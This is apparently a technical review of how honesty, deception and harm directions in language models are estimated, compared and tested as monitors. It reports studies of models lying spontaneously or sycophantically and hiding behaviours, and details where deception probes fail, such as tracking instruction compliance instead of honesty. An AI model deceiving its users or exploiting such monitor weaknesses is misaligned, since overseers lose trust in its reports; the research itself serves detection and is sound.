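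A direction can also fail when it is reused without refitting. Jayabahu took directions trained on prompts that stated a bit and applied them to prompts where the model had to infer it. In a Gemma model, the AUROC of these frozen directions fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Comparing truth directions across prompts or models needs both tests, because the frozen direction shows whether the same vector still works and refitting shows whether the information is still linearly readable.

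### Few direct comparisons of estimators

Several studies apply different estimators to the same truth data, but they mostly compare accuracy or effects on the model's output. *How well do truth probes generalise*, the broadest of these, trained eight kinds of probe on 18 datasets at 10 layers of Llama 2 13B. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy available from training on the test dataset. The best probe, a difference of means, recovered 93%. Linear discriminants did better than differences of means on data like their training set but worse on other datasets. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) compared many of the same estimators.

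In the more capable models, Bao and colleagues found only negligible differences in accuracy between logistic regression, a small neural network, a difference of means and a support vector machine. But two probes can be equally accurate and have very different vectors, as the near-zero cosines above show.

*The Geometry of Truth* measured how strongly each direction could shift a model's output toward labeling false statements as true and true ones as false. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled the altered statements as confidently as real examples of the other class. The table averages the scores over both kinds of shift and four truth datasets.

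| Model | Logistic probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The difference of means was clearly better in the smaller model, but the gap almost disappeared in the larger one. The method of setting the length may explain part of the gap. The paper scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with unit vector ŵ, this gives

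(ŵ · δ) ŵ

where δ is the difference of means. The logistic vector is therefore shorter than δ by a factor equal to the cosine between them. With a cosine of 0.5, the logistic probe gets a push half as long.

A direction's strong effect on truth judgements does not prove that it represents truth. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction computed from likely and unlikely nonfactual text scored 0.70 for changing judgements from false to true and 0.54 for the reverse. The test statements were translations of Spanish words, for which truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95. Testing on negated statements, where the correlation was negative, would better show whether a direction represents truth or text probability.

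*Truth is Universal* reports that Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 95% accurate when tested on lies in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But the classifier also uses a separate direction for polarity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of estimating the truth direction differently.

Even that method's name can describe procedures that give different vectors. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its truth direction as the result of a least-squares regression of the labels on the activations. With equal numbers of true and false statements, this gives S⁻¹δ, which is parallel to the linear discriminant. Regressing the activations on the labels is also least squares, but it gives a multiple of δ. A replication would therefore need to specify which regression it used.

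A direct comparison would split a truth dataset in half, fit every estimator to each half, and report the cosines between directions from the same estimator and from different estimators. Said and colleagues compared directions from the same estimator for sentiment and found that probe weights were less stable than differences of means. If the same holds for truth, a low cosine between a logistic probe's truth direction and a difference of means could come mostly from noise in the probe.

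## Do honesty and deception directions agree with one another?

Published honesty and deception directions often disagree, mostly because researchers build them from different contrasts and mean different things by honesty. The choice of estimator also matters, but its effect is less consistent.

### Four things a direction may track

A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model asserts only what it believes. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Representation Engineering*, which introduced the best-known honesty direction. A direction that separates honest from deceptive text could track the truth of the statement, an instruction to be honest, an intention to deceive, or the style of deceptive writing. These usually occur together in training data, but they can come apart:

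| Case | Statement is true | Told to deceive | Means to deceive | Deceptive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | No | No | No |
| Unprompted lie to protect an employer | No | No | Yes | No |
| True answer that misleads by omission | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| True fact that a researcher inserts after an instruction to lie | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Short story about a swindler | Not applicable | No | No | Yes |

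If two of these properties always match in the training data, honesty directions face the same aliasing problem as truth directions.

### Two recipes for an honesty direction

Zou and colleagues placed each true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so only the instruction differs within a pair. They subtracted the paired activations at each token, reversed the sign of every other difference, and used the first principal component as the direction. Reversing the signs keeps the average difference close to zero, so subtracting that average before PCA does not remove the contrast between the instructions.

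The direction distinguished the two instructions in held-out examples with over 90% accuracy, but this test did not involve any lies. Zou and colleagues also used the direction as a lie detector by adding up scores across 20 layers. The detector responded to both deliberate falsehoods and hallucinations, though hallucinations need not be dishonest under Zou and colleagues' definition.

Their steering results suggest that one direction captures only part of the effect of such instructions. On TruthfulQA, adding a fixed direction raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 42.4%. Recomputing the difference between a truthful and an untruthful instruction for each input raised it to 54.0%.

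*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) kept almost the same data but replaced PCA with logistic regression and left out the last five tokens of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe then receives "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the sentence true or false.

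The Goldowsky-Dill paper reported that its probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2% but did not change the direction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a logistic probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. Comparing this probe with their instruction-based probe shows the effect of changing the data. Comparing the instruction-based probe with Zou and colleagues' direction mainly shows the effect of changing the estimator. Comparing the role-play probe with Zou and colleagues' direction mixes the two effects.

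### Earlier probes on personas that assert falsehoods

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing characters who reject established facts. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if it fits the persona.

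In the original responses, the system prompt alone is enough to identify the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones, averaged over personas. The last column comes from a separate test of compliance with instructions, described below.

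| What the probe's training data contrast | Original prompts, Llama 3.3 70B | Same prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | Same prompt, Gemma 3 27B | Same prompt, Gemma 4 31B | Compliance test, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.626 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.201 | 0.547 | 0.069 |
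| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.916 | 0.046 |
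| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well on Llama with the original prompts, but with a shared prompt, some rank false answers as more honest than true ones. Inserting answers the model would not have given in that context does not explain the drop, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead.

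### What the failures have in common

Many of the probes seem to track whether a response follows instructions. In the compliance test, the model must answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The response "(13)" is correct but breaks the rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probe versions scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the wrong answer in the required format as more honest. The ninth scored 0.956, but its sign appears to be reversed, since it scored only 0.196 on the original persona responses.

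Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether probes track a response's likelihood or its agreement with a belief that the prompt attributes to the persona. On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The results were less uniform in the Gemma models. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 on the personas with a shared prompt, so some other property must also affect the probe.

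The researchers' own probe succeeds because of the content of its training data, not the amount. They started with the true and false statements in chat format and added yes/no questions with a system prompt telling the model to give the wrong answer. They included both answers to each question and labelled them by factual correctness, so a probe that tracks obedience gets these examples wrong. On Llama, adding such questions while keeping the original topics raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.975. Including another topic made almost no difference. By contrast, the largest training set in the comparison, with 129,776 responses, produced the probe that scored 0.032 on compliance.

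The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confounder. The persona scores are stronger evidence, because the training data contain no such personas. But the probe scored only 0.693 on the British wizard persona in Gemma 3 with a shared prompt.

Jayabahu found more direct evidence that some deception probes detect the instruction. In his game with a secret bit, probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not rank actual lies consistently. They still separated the instructions when the response stated no bit and so could not be a lie.

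### Choosing a probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They trained 2,000 logistic probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements, and it explained 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they don't measure the effect of the estimator, which was the same throughout.

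The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive. However, the training label is the instruction, so we would expect the same large effect from its wording if the probes tracked instructions.

They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception and compared the resulting probes' scores on ten test datasets. The probes fell into four groups, one with a single member:

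| Kinds of deception | Average correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Counterfeit (inventing sources) | Only one probe |

Some of this correlation may come from pooling ten datasets, because any feature that differs between the datasets can raise or lower many probes' scores together. Correlated scores also don't imply similar vectors, as the directions for shared user preferences showed.

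The standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test data.

Choosing the best probe on the test data inflates its score, because a probe can win partly by chance. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. If every probe had a true AUROC of 0.70 on it, the standard error of each measured AUROC would be about 0.07. The best of 16 probes would then score about 0.13 above its true AUROC if the errors were independent, or 0.09 if they had a correlation of 0.5. These inflations are close to the reported average gain of 0.108, although they would be smaller on the larger datasets.

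Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe using half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. But for the split-half check they reported ranks rather than the gain in AUROC, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be without selection on the test data.

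The largest gain, on questions where a model faces pressure to deny known facts, is also less impressive than it looks, because reversing the sign of the standard probe would achieve most of it. The standard probe scored 0.374, its reversed version would score 0.626, and the best specialised probe scored 0.697. In one example, a company spokesperson is under pressure to protect the firm's reputation, and the standard probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive. This resembles the compliance failures, because telling the truth goes against the assigned role.

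### Instructed and spontaneous deception

A monitor needs to catch lies that nobody asked for, but most training data come from models that researchers told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares these two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Its spontaneous scenarios give the model a fact and a reason to hide it, such as a factory injury that would lead to heavy fines. The paper studies fabrication, which asserts something false, and omission, which leaves out something relevant.

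At response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At the last prompt token, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. Without repeated estimates of each direction, we can't tell how much sampling noise lowered these cosines. The labeling also differed, with instructed examples labeled according to the prompt and spontaneous ones by a language model that judged the response.

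Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception were at best 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous examples. This asymmetry is small, but the 89% depends on a favourable choice of layer and tokens, and the same kind of probe was at chance in two earlier layers. Transfer was much worse when probes had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

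For steering, Luikham used directions from the last prompt token. The table gives the average deception score, from 0 to 100, when he steered towards deception.

| Prompts and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
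| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Told to be honest, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |

Luikham concludes that instructed directions generally steer better, but here the advantage is clear only for fabrication. For omission, the spontaneous direction steered better on spontaneous prompts and about equally well on the others.

The comparison with random directions matters most in Luikham's test of suppression. Among responses that contained fabrication before steering, steering against the instructed direction made 97% honest, and steering against the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Random directions made 35% honest on average, although they barely changed the average score across all scenarios. Luikham had selected responses with high initial scores, so some may have been borderline cases that any disturbance would change. Compared with random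 directions, the gains are about 62 and 51 percentage points. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small: the percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 responses.

Directions extracted at the last prompt token steered the model better than those from response tokens, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that token was only 53% accurate. Whether the model will lie may not yet be determined at that point, even though steering there can still cause it to lie.

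Other detectors lose more accuracy when models lie without being told to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted deception and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and checked that the models acknowledged it in their written reasoning. Detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50–0.65 on these models.

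Ying and colleagues studied sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an average AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the 70B Llama base model, but only 0.62 in the chat model. A probe trained on all the datasets together also detected sycophantic lies, so a shared direction does exist, even though the narrower probes did not find it.

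### Unsupervised probes and polarity

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) avoids labels for truth or honesty altogether. It adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trains a probe whose two outputs, p₊ and p₋, should behave like probabilities of opposite claims. It minimises the average of

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Swapping p₊ and p₋ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method cannot determine which end of the direction means true. Any other property that reverses between the two versions could also give a low loss.

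Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether CCS probes treat opposite claims consistently. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, some of which differed only by the word "not". If s and h are the probe's outputs for the safe and harmful statements, their two measures are:

- Polar consistency is ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²]. It becomes negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other.
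- The contradiction index is s₊h₊ + s₋h₋, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

For example, outputs of s₊ = 0.92, s₋ = 0.08, h₊ = 0.11 and h₋ = 0.89 give a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17. Swapping the safe and harmful outputs gives the same values. The measures can therefore show that a probe is consistent, but labels are needed to show that it favours the safe statement. Polar consistency is also zero when every output is 0.5, so it means little without the contradiction index.

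As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with a meaningless string in tests of 16 models. Scores got worse for the models that had separated safe from harmful statements well, but not for the others. This is evidence that the successful probes used the meaning of the negation and not just the presence of an extra word. It does not show that the probes found honesty, because the contrast was between harmful and safe claims.

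### Estimator, data or definition?

When probes are trained on the same data, the type of probe explains only a small share of the variation in AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained five types of probe on the same data and tested them on four kinds of lie at two layers of a Mistral model. In an analysis of variance on the 40 AUROCs, the kind of lie and the layer account for about 91% of the variance. The type of probe accounts for the remaining 9%, with 2% from consistent differences between probes and 7% from differences that vary by test. Two probes can still differ widely on a single test, as when logistic regression scored 0.84 and the difference of means scored 0.44.

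The persona results show the same contrast between consistent and inconsistent effects. With a shared prompt, replacing PCA with logistic regression on nearly the same instruction data changed the AUROC by −0.39 in Llama, +0.41 in Gemma 3 and +0.06 in Gemma 4. Keeping logistic regression but replacing the instructions with role-plays raised it by 0.38, 0.14 and 0.23 respectively. The two effects were similar in average size, but only the change of data helped in every model. The estimator's effect may partly reflect layer depth, because in Llama the PCA direction came from layer 34 and the logistic probe from layer 22.

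Training data have the largest measured effect. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the instruction pair alone explained about 71% of the variance in accuracy. We can't add this figure to the 9% for the estimator, because the two studies varied different things. Both figures are about accuracy, so neither shows how much of the angle between two directions is due to the data or the estimator.

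The effect of the definition can't be expressed as a similar percentage, because changing the definition changes which answers count as correct. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest and counted its true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. With the same activations and estimator, reversing the labels would reverse the probe and give 0.72. If a model plays a flat-earther and a probe rates its in-character answer as honest, the probe is wrong under von Klinski and colleagues' definition but could be right under a definition based on the persona's sincerity.

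## Which safety conclusions does an unstable direction undermine?

An unstable direction mainly undermines conclusions about the direction itself, such as a claim that fine-tuning rotated it. Conclusions about what a particular vector does are safer, because researchers can test that vector on new data.

### What each conclusion needs

| Conclusion | What has to be stable | What an unstable vector does |
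|---|---|---|
| A monitor works | Its scores on new inputs, especially near the threshold | Nothing, if the scores hold up |
| Steering works | The change in the model's output | Weakens the push |
| The model relies on this direction | The vector and the effect of ablating it | Can hide real reliance, and leaves open which direction the model uses |
| Two concepts are separate | Both vectors | Can make one concept look like two |
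| Training has moved a concept | The vectors before and after training | Can make an unmoved concept look rotated |

Recommending a way of building monitors involves a broader claim than deploying a single monitor. The recommendation implies that vectors extracted from other samples would also work, though they need not point in the same direction.

An unstable direction undermines claims about whether a model relies on a concept more than claims about steering, because researchers can steer more strongly to make up for a poor estimate but can't do the same with ablation. With a reliability of 0.6, ablating a difference of means leaves about 40% of the component along the target direction. If the behaviour persists after ablation, the model may therefore still rely on the target direction.

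Instability can still be a warning sign for steering. Braun suggests that when activation differences point in different directions, as they did in the datasets that were hard to steer, no single vector added to every input can reproduce the behaviour well.

### Detecting harmful requests in 12 models

An unstable direction does not undermine the conclusion that harmful requests can be detected. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed a difference of means from 100 harmful and 100 ordinary instructions in each of 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a variant whose refusals other developers had removed. He first deleted the final punctuation from every prompt. The harmful prompts ended in a full stop and the ordinary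 ones usually didn't, so punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly.

The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, including 250 that only sound harmful. The table gives averages over the 12 models. The second method starts from the difference of means and adjusts it to increase a smooth approximation of the AUROC.

| Direction | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
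|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Adjusted to increase AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |

The difference of means performed about as well with 50 examples per class as with 100, averaged over five random subsamples. This result supports the method even if the directions from different subsamples had low cosine similarity.

Detection rates at a 1% false positive rate support a weaker conclusion than the AUROC does. The two directions in the table are only 9 degrees apart on average and their AUROCs differ by 0.007, but one detects 9 percentage points more harmful prompts. For the difference of means, the share detected ranged from 53% to 87% across models. These estimates are also imprecise, because the threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring of 750 harmless prompts. For one Qwen base model, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 76%.

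If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that performed as well as the difference of means did on average would raise about 71 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones per 100,000 requests. Performance also fell on the two datasets that supplied no training examples, where even the adjusted direction caught only 60% and 65% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary instructions. More than half of the harmful test prompts came from the third dataset, which supplied the training examples. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that reads the text itself, caught 99.6% of all the harmful test prompts.

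These results support the claim that a linear signal for harmful requests exists in all 12 models, but they don't identify a single "harm direction". In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction from last-token activations with one from max-pooled activations, which keep the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. The two were 73 degrees apart on average, yet each had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the other's activations. When he removed the last-token direction from the max-pooled activations and fitted a new direction, detection hardly changed. A max-pooled vector mixes coordinates from different tokens, so it may never occur as an activation at any one position. A direction that separates such vectors can therefore detect harmful requests well even if later layers don't use it.

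### The noise ceiling

To judge whether two concepts are separate or training has moved one, we need to know how low a cosine noise alone could produce. Suppose we estimate two directions from separate examples:

a = δ_A + e_A and b = δ_B + e_B

Here δ_A and δ_B are the targets, and e_A and e_B are independent noise. As with split-half agreement, the noise makes each estimate longer but on average adds nothing to the dot product. If R_A is the reliability of a, then

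- E[a · b] = δ_A · δ_B
- E[‖a‖²] = ‖δ_A‖² / R_A

and the same holds for b. Dividing the expected dot product by the typical lengths gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R_A R_B)

This is the attenuation formula Charles Spearman published for correlations in 1904. The factor √(R_A R_B) is the noise ceiling, the cosine we would expect if both estimates had the same target.

Suppose an honesty direction has a reliability of 0.6 both before and after fine-tuning, and the two estimates have a cosine of 0.6. Taken at face value, that is a rotation of 53 degrees. But the ceiling is √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6, so we would expect this result even if fine-tuning had not moved the direction at all. The cosine is therefore no evidence of rotation. It isn't strong evidence against rotation either, because the answer depends heavily on the reliability:

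| Reliability of both estimates | True cosine implied by an observed 0.6 | Angle between the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 31° |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 41° |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 48° |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 53° |

The formula requires the reliability of the full samples. If a study reports split-half agreement, we must first apply the Spearman–Brown correction, which turns an agreement of 0.43 into a reliability of 0.6. A ceiling of 0.43 would be too low and could hide a real rotation.

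Said and colleagues calculated this ceiling for pairs of sentiment directions, one extracted from texts by native writers and the other from human translations of English texts. At the last token in the smallest Gemma model, the two Yoruba directions had a cosine of 0.058. The ceiling was only 0.082, so even identical targets would be expected to give a cosine near zero, and the low value is not good evidence that the directions are unrelated. For Hausa, the cosine was 0.464 and the ceiling 0.641, which implies a true cosine of 0.72. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for the average effect of noise but does not make the estimate more precise, and the 95% interval for the observed cosine runs from −0.04 to 0.97.

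The correction is small for Joad and colleagues' refusal categories because noise was low. The average cosine between safety refusals and refusals of impossible or unclear requests is 0.42, so the true cosine is at most about 0.45.

### When shared examples push the cosine above the ceiling

The formula assumes that the two estimates have independent noise. If they use the same or related texts, part of the noise is common to both, and the expected cosine becomes

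true cosine × √(R_A R_B) + ρ √[(1 − R_A)(1 − R_B)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two noise vectors. The second term can lift the result well above the ceiling.

Said and colleagues also translated the native texts into English and back. In all 15 combinations of model, language and readout, the cosine between the native and back-translated directions exceeded the ceiling. For Yoruba in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was 0.517 against a ceiling of 0.290. Correlated noise is a likely explanation, because a back-translated message keeps the topic and many of the peculiarities of the original. If the two targets were identical, a noise correlation of about 0.32 would be enough to produce the Yoruba figure.

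The same problem arises when researchers run identical prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose both reliabilities are 0.6 and ρ is 0.5. If the direction did not move, the two estimates would have a cosine of 0.8, so an observed cosine of 0.6 would imply a true rotation of 48 degrees. Shared prompts can also hide a rotation. If ρ were 0.9, true directions 46 degrees apart would still give estimates with a cosine of about 0.78. Using separate prompts for the two estimates removes this shared noise, so the simple formula applies.

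Training probably did move the harm direction in Gemma 3, one of the four model families in Llorente-Saguer's results. In the other three, the harm directions of the base and instruction-tuned models were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and the base model's direction worked almost as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own. In Gemma 3, the angle was 73 degrees. At a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction caught 71% of harmful prompts in the base model but only 17.5% in the tuned model, where the tuned model's own direction caught 75%.

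Sampling noise alone could produce a wide angle between the two models' vectors, but it would not explain why a vector that works in one model fails in the other. The failed transfer is therefore better evidence of change than the angle. It doesn't show exactly what changed, since training could have moved the class averages or changed the spread around them.

### Different vectors with the same effect on the output

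Even a perfectly reliable vector may not be the only one that produces a given behaviour. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath argue that we can never recover a unique steering vector from a model's outputs.

Their proof starts from the logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next token. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately proportional to the push:

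logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then for any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

Every vector of the form v + βv₀ therefore has the same effect as v. The directions with no effect form the null space of J, and if that space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect as v.

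For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and its output depends only on the first coordinate. Steering with (1, 0), (1, 2) or (1, −2) then has the same effect, although the last two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

The algebra is correct, but its relevance to a real model depends on three conditions:

- The push must be small enough for the linear approximation. The error grows with the square of the steering strength, and researchers often steer strongly.
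- J must have a null space. A model has far more logits than activation coordinates, so every direction could have some effect. The paper argues that many directions have very little effect, which makes vectors nearly equivalent only while β is not too large.
- The same v₀ must have no effect on any prompt, because each prompt has its own Jacobian.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 of 4,096 dimensions matter in a Llama model and 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But these estimates come from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, which measures how activations vary, not which changes affect the output. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 dimensions. The method would therefore have found a large "null space" in either model, even if the output depended on every dimension.

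The argument also covers less than its title suggests. A difference of means is computed from activations, not outputs, and converges to one vector with enough data. The ambiguity is in which vector we can infer from successful steering. Ablation can distinguish some vectors that steering can't. In the two-dimensional example, ablating (1, 0) removes the whole first coordinate from the activation (1, 0), while ablating (1, 2) removes only a fifth of it.

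### Do the experiments show equivalence?

To test the argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 contrast pairs for each. They added a random perpendicular vector to each trait's vector, steered with the sum, and had classifiers score the generated text for the trait. They then compared these scores with the scores from steering with the trait's vector alone, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Over ten random vectors, the average size of d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. They treat two sets of scores as equivalent when the size of d is below 0.2.

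The added random vector may have been too small to matter. It had length one, but the paper does not state v's length, and its formula for v does not scale v to length one. If v had length 10, adding the random vector would change v's direction by less than 6 degrees, and the two steered outputs would be similar whether or not J had a null space.

It is also unclear whether steering with v changed the traits. The paper plots scores at strengths from 0 to 3 but has no table comparing steered and unsteered text. In an earlier version, scores for the perpendicular vector alone were 96–102% of those for v. According to the theory, a vector in the null space has no effect, so text steered with it should score the same as unsteered text. If v gives the same score too, the simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the trait.

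An observed Cohen's d below 0.2 does not establish equivalence either. Cohen proposed 0.2 as a rough guide to a small effect. With 100 independent outputs per vector, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so even an observed d of zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.28. An equivalence test would require the whole confidence interval to fit within a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2 and a true difference of zero, the test would need about 430 outputs per vector to have an 80% chance of passing. Using the same prompts for both vectors could reduce that number.

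The margin also has to be small compared with the steering effect. If v raised a trait by d = 0.25 over unsteered text, a vector with a fifth of that effect would still fall within a margin of 0.2.

These problems affect the paper's most striking result. For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and a PCA vector had a cosine of −0.54, yet the outputs from steering with each differed by only d = 0.19. In the linear account, two such vectors can have the same effect if other components of the PCA vector compensate for its opposite push along v. But d would also be small if neither vector affected sentiment. Steering with −v would help distinguish these explanations, because a vector that works should have a different effect from its reverse. Two of the ten comparisons between difference-of-means and PCA vectors exceeded the threshold, at 0.23 and 0.25.

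Other results in the paper fit poorly with the claim of equivalence. With 50 perpendicular vectors per trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten trait-model combinations. The earlier version tested four kinds of prompt. All 24 values were above 0.2, and the largest was 0.63, but the paper still called the vectors largely equivalent.

A test on the logits avoids the classifiers but uses an uninformative control. The earlier version reports the ratio

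‖logits(v) − logits(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖logits(v) − logits(v_rand)‖

where v⊥ is perpendicular to v and all three vectors have the same length. The paper takes values below one as evidence that v⊥ does less than a random vector. But the numerator measures the effect of adding one vector, while the denominator measures the effect of removing v and adding another. If every direction affected the logits equally, the numerator would be proportional to 1 and the denominator to √2, giving a ratio of 0.71. The six reported ratios average 0.70, about what we would expect with no null space at all. In the current version's Qwen results, a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted the logits about as much as steering with v did.

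The experiments therefore add little to the proof. The refusal directions that have similar steering effects are better evidence that different vectors can produce the same behaviour, because adding them clearly changed what the models did.

Extra assumptions might single out one vector. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a workshop version of the paper, proposes statistical independence, sparsity, and consistency across prompts and layers. The earlier full version leaves testing such assumptions to future work. Sparsity may not be enough in practice, because sparse autoencoders rely on it and their features can still change with the random seed.

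### Perpendicular vectors and separate concepts

Two vectors can work through the same mechanism even if their cosine is near zero and both are reliable. Suppose a behaviour depends on one axis t. Two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.7 with t, and 25 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.2 with it. Steering along any of those 25 at five times the usual strength has the same effect along t as steering along t itself at the usual strength.

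*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No pair had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering for one trait also changed others. The paper concludes that several distinct perturbations lead to the same behaviour. But the vectors could instead share a small component that drives the behaviour, or the probes behind them could be so noisy that even two estimates of the same trait's vector would have a low cosine. To test the first explanation, researchers could find the component that best predicts the common effect, remove it from all five vectors, and steer again. Reliability estimates would test the second.

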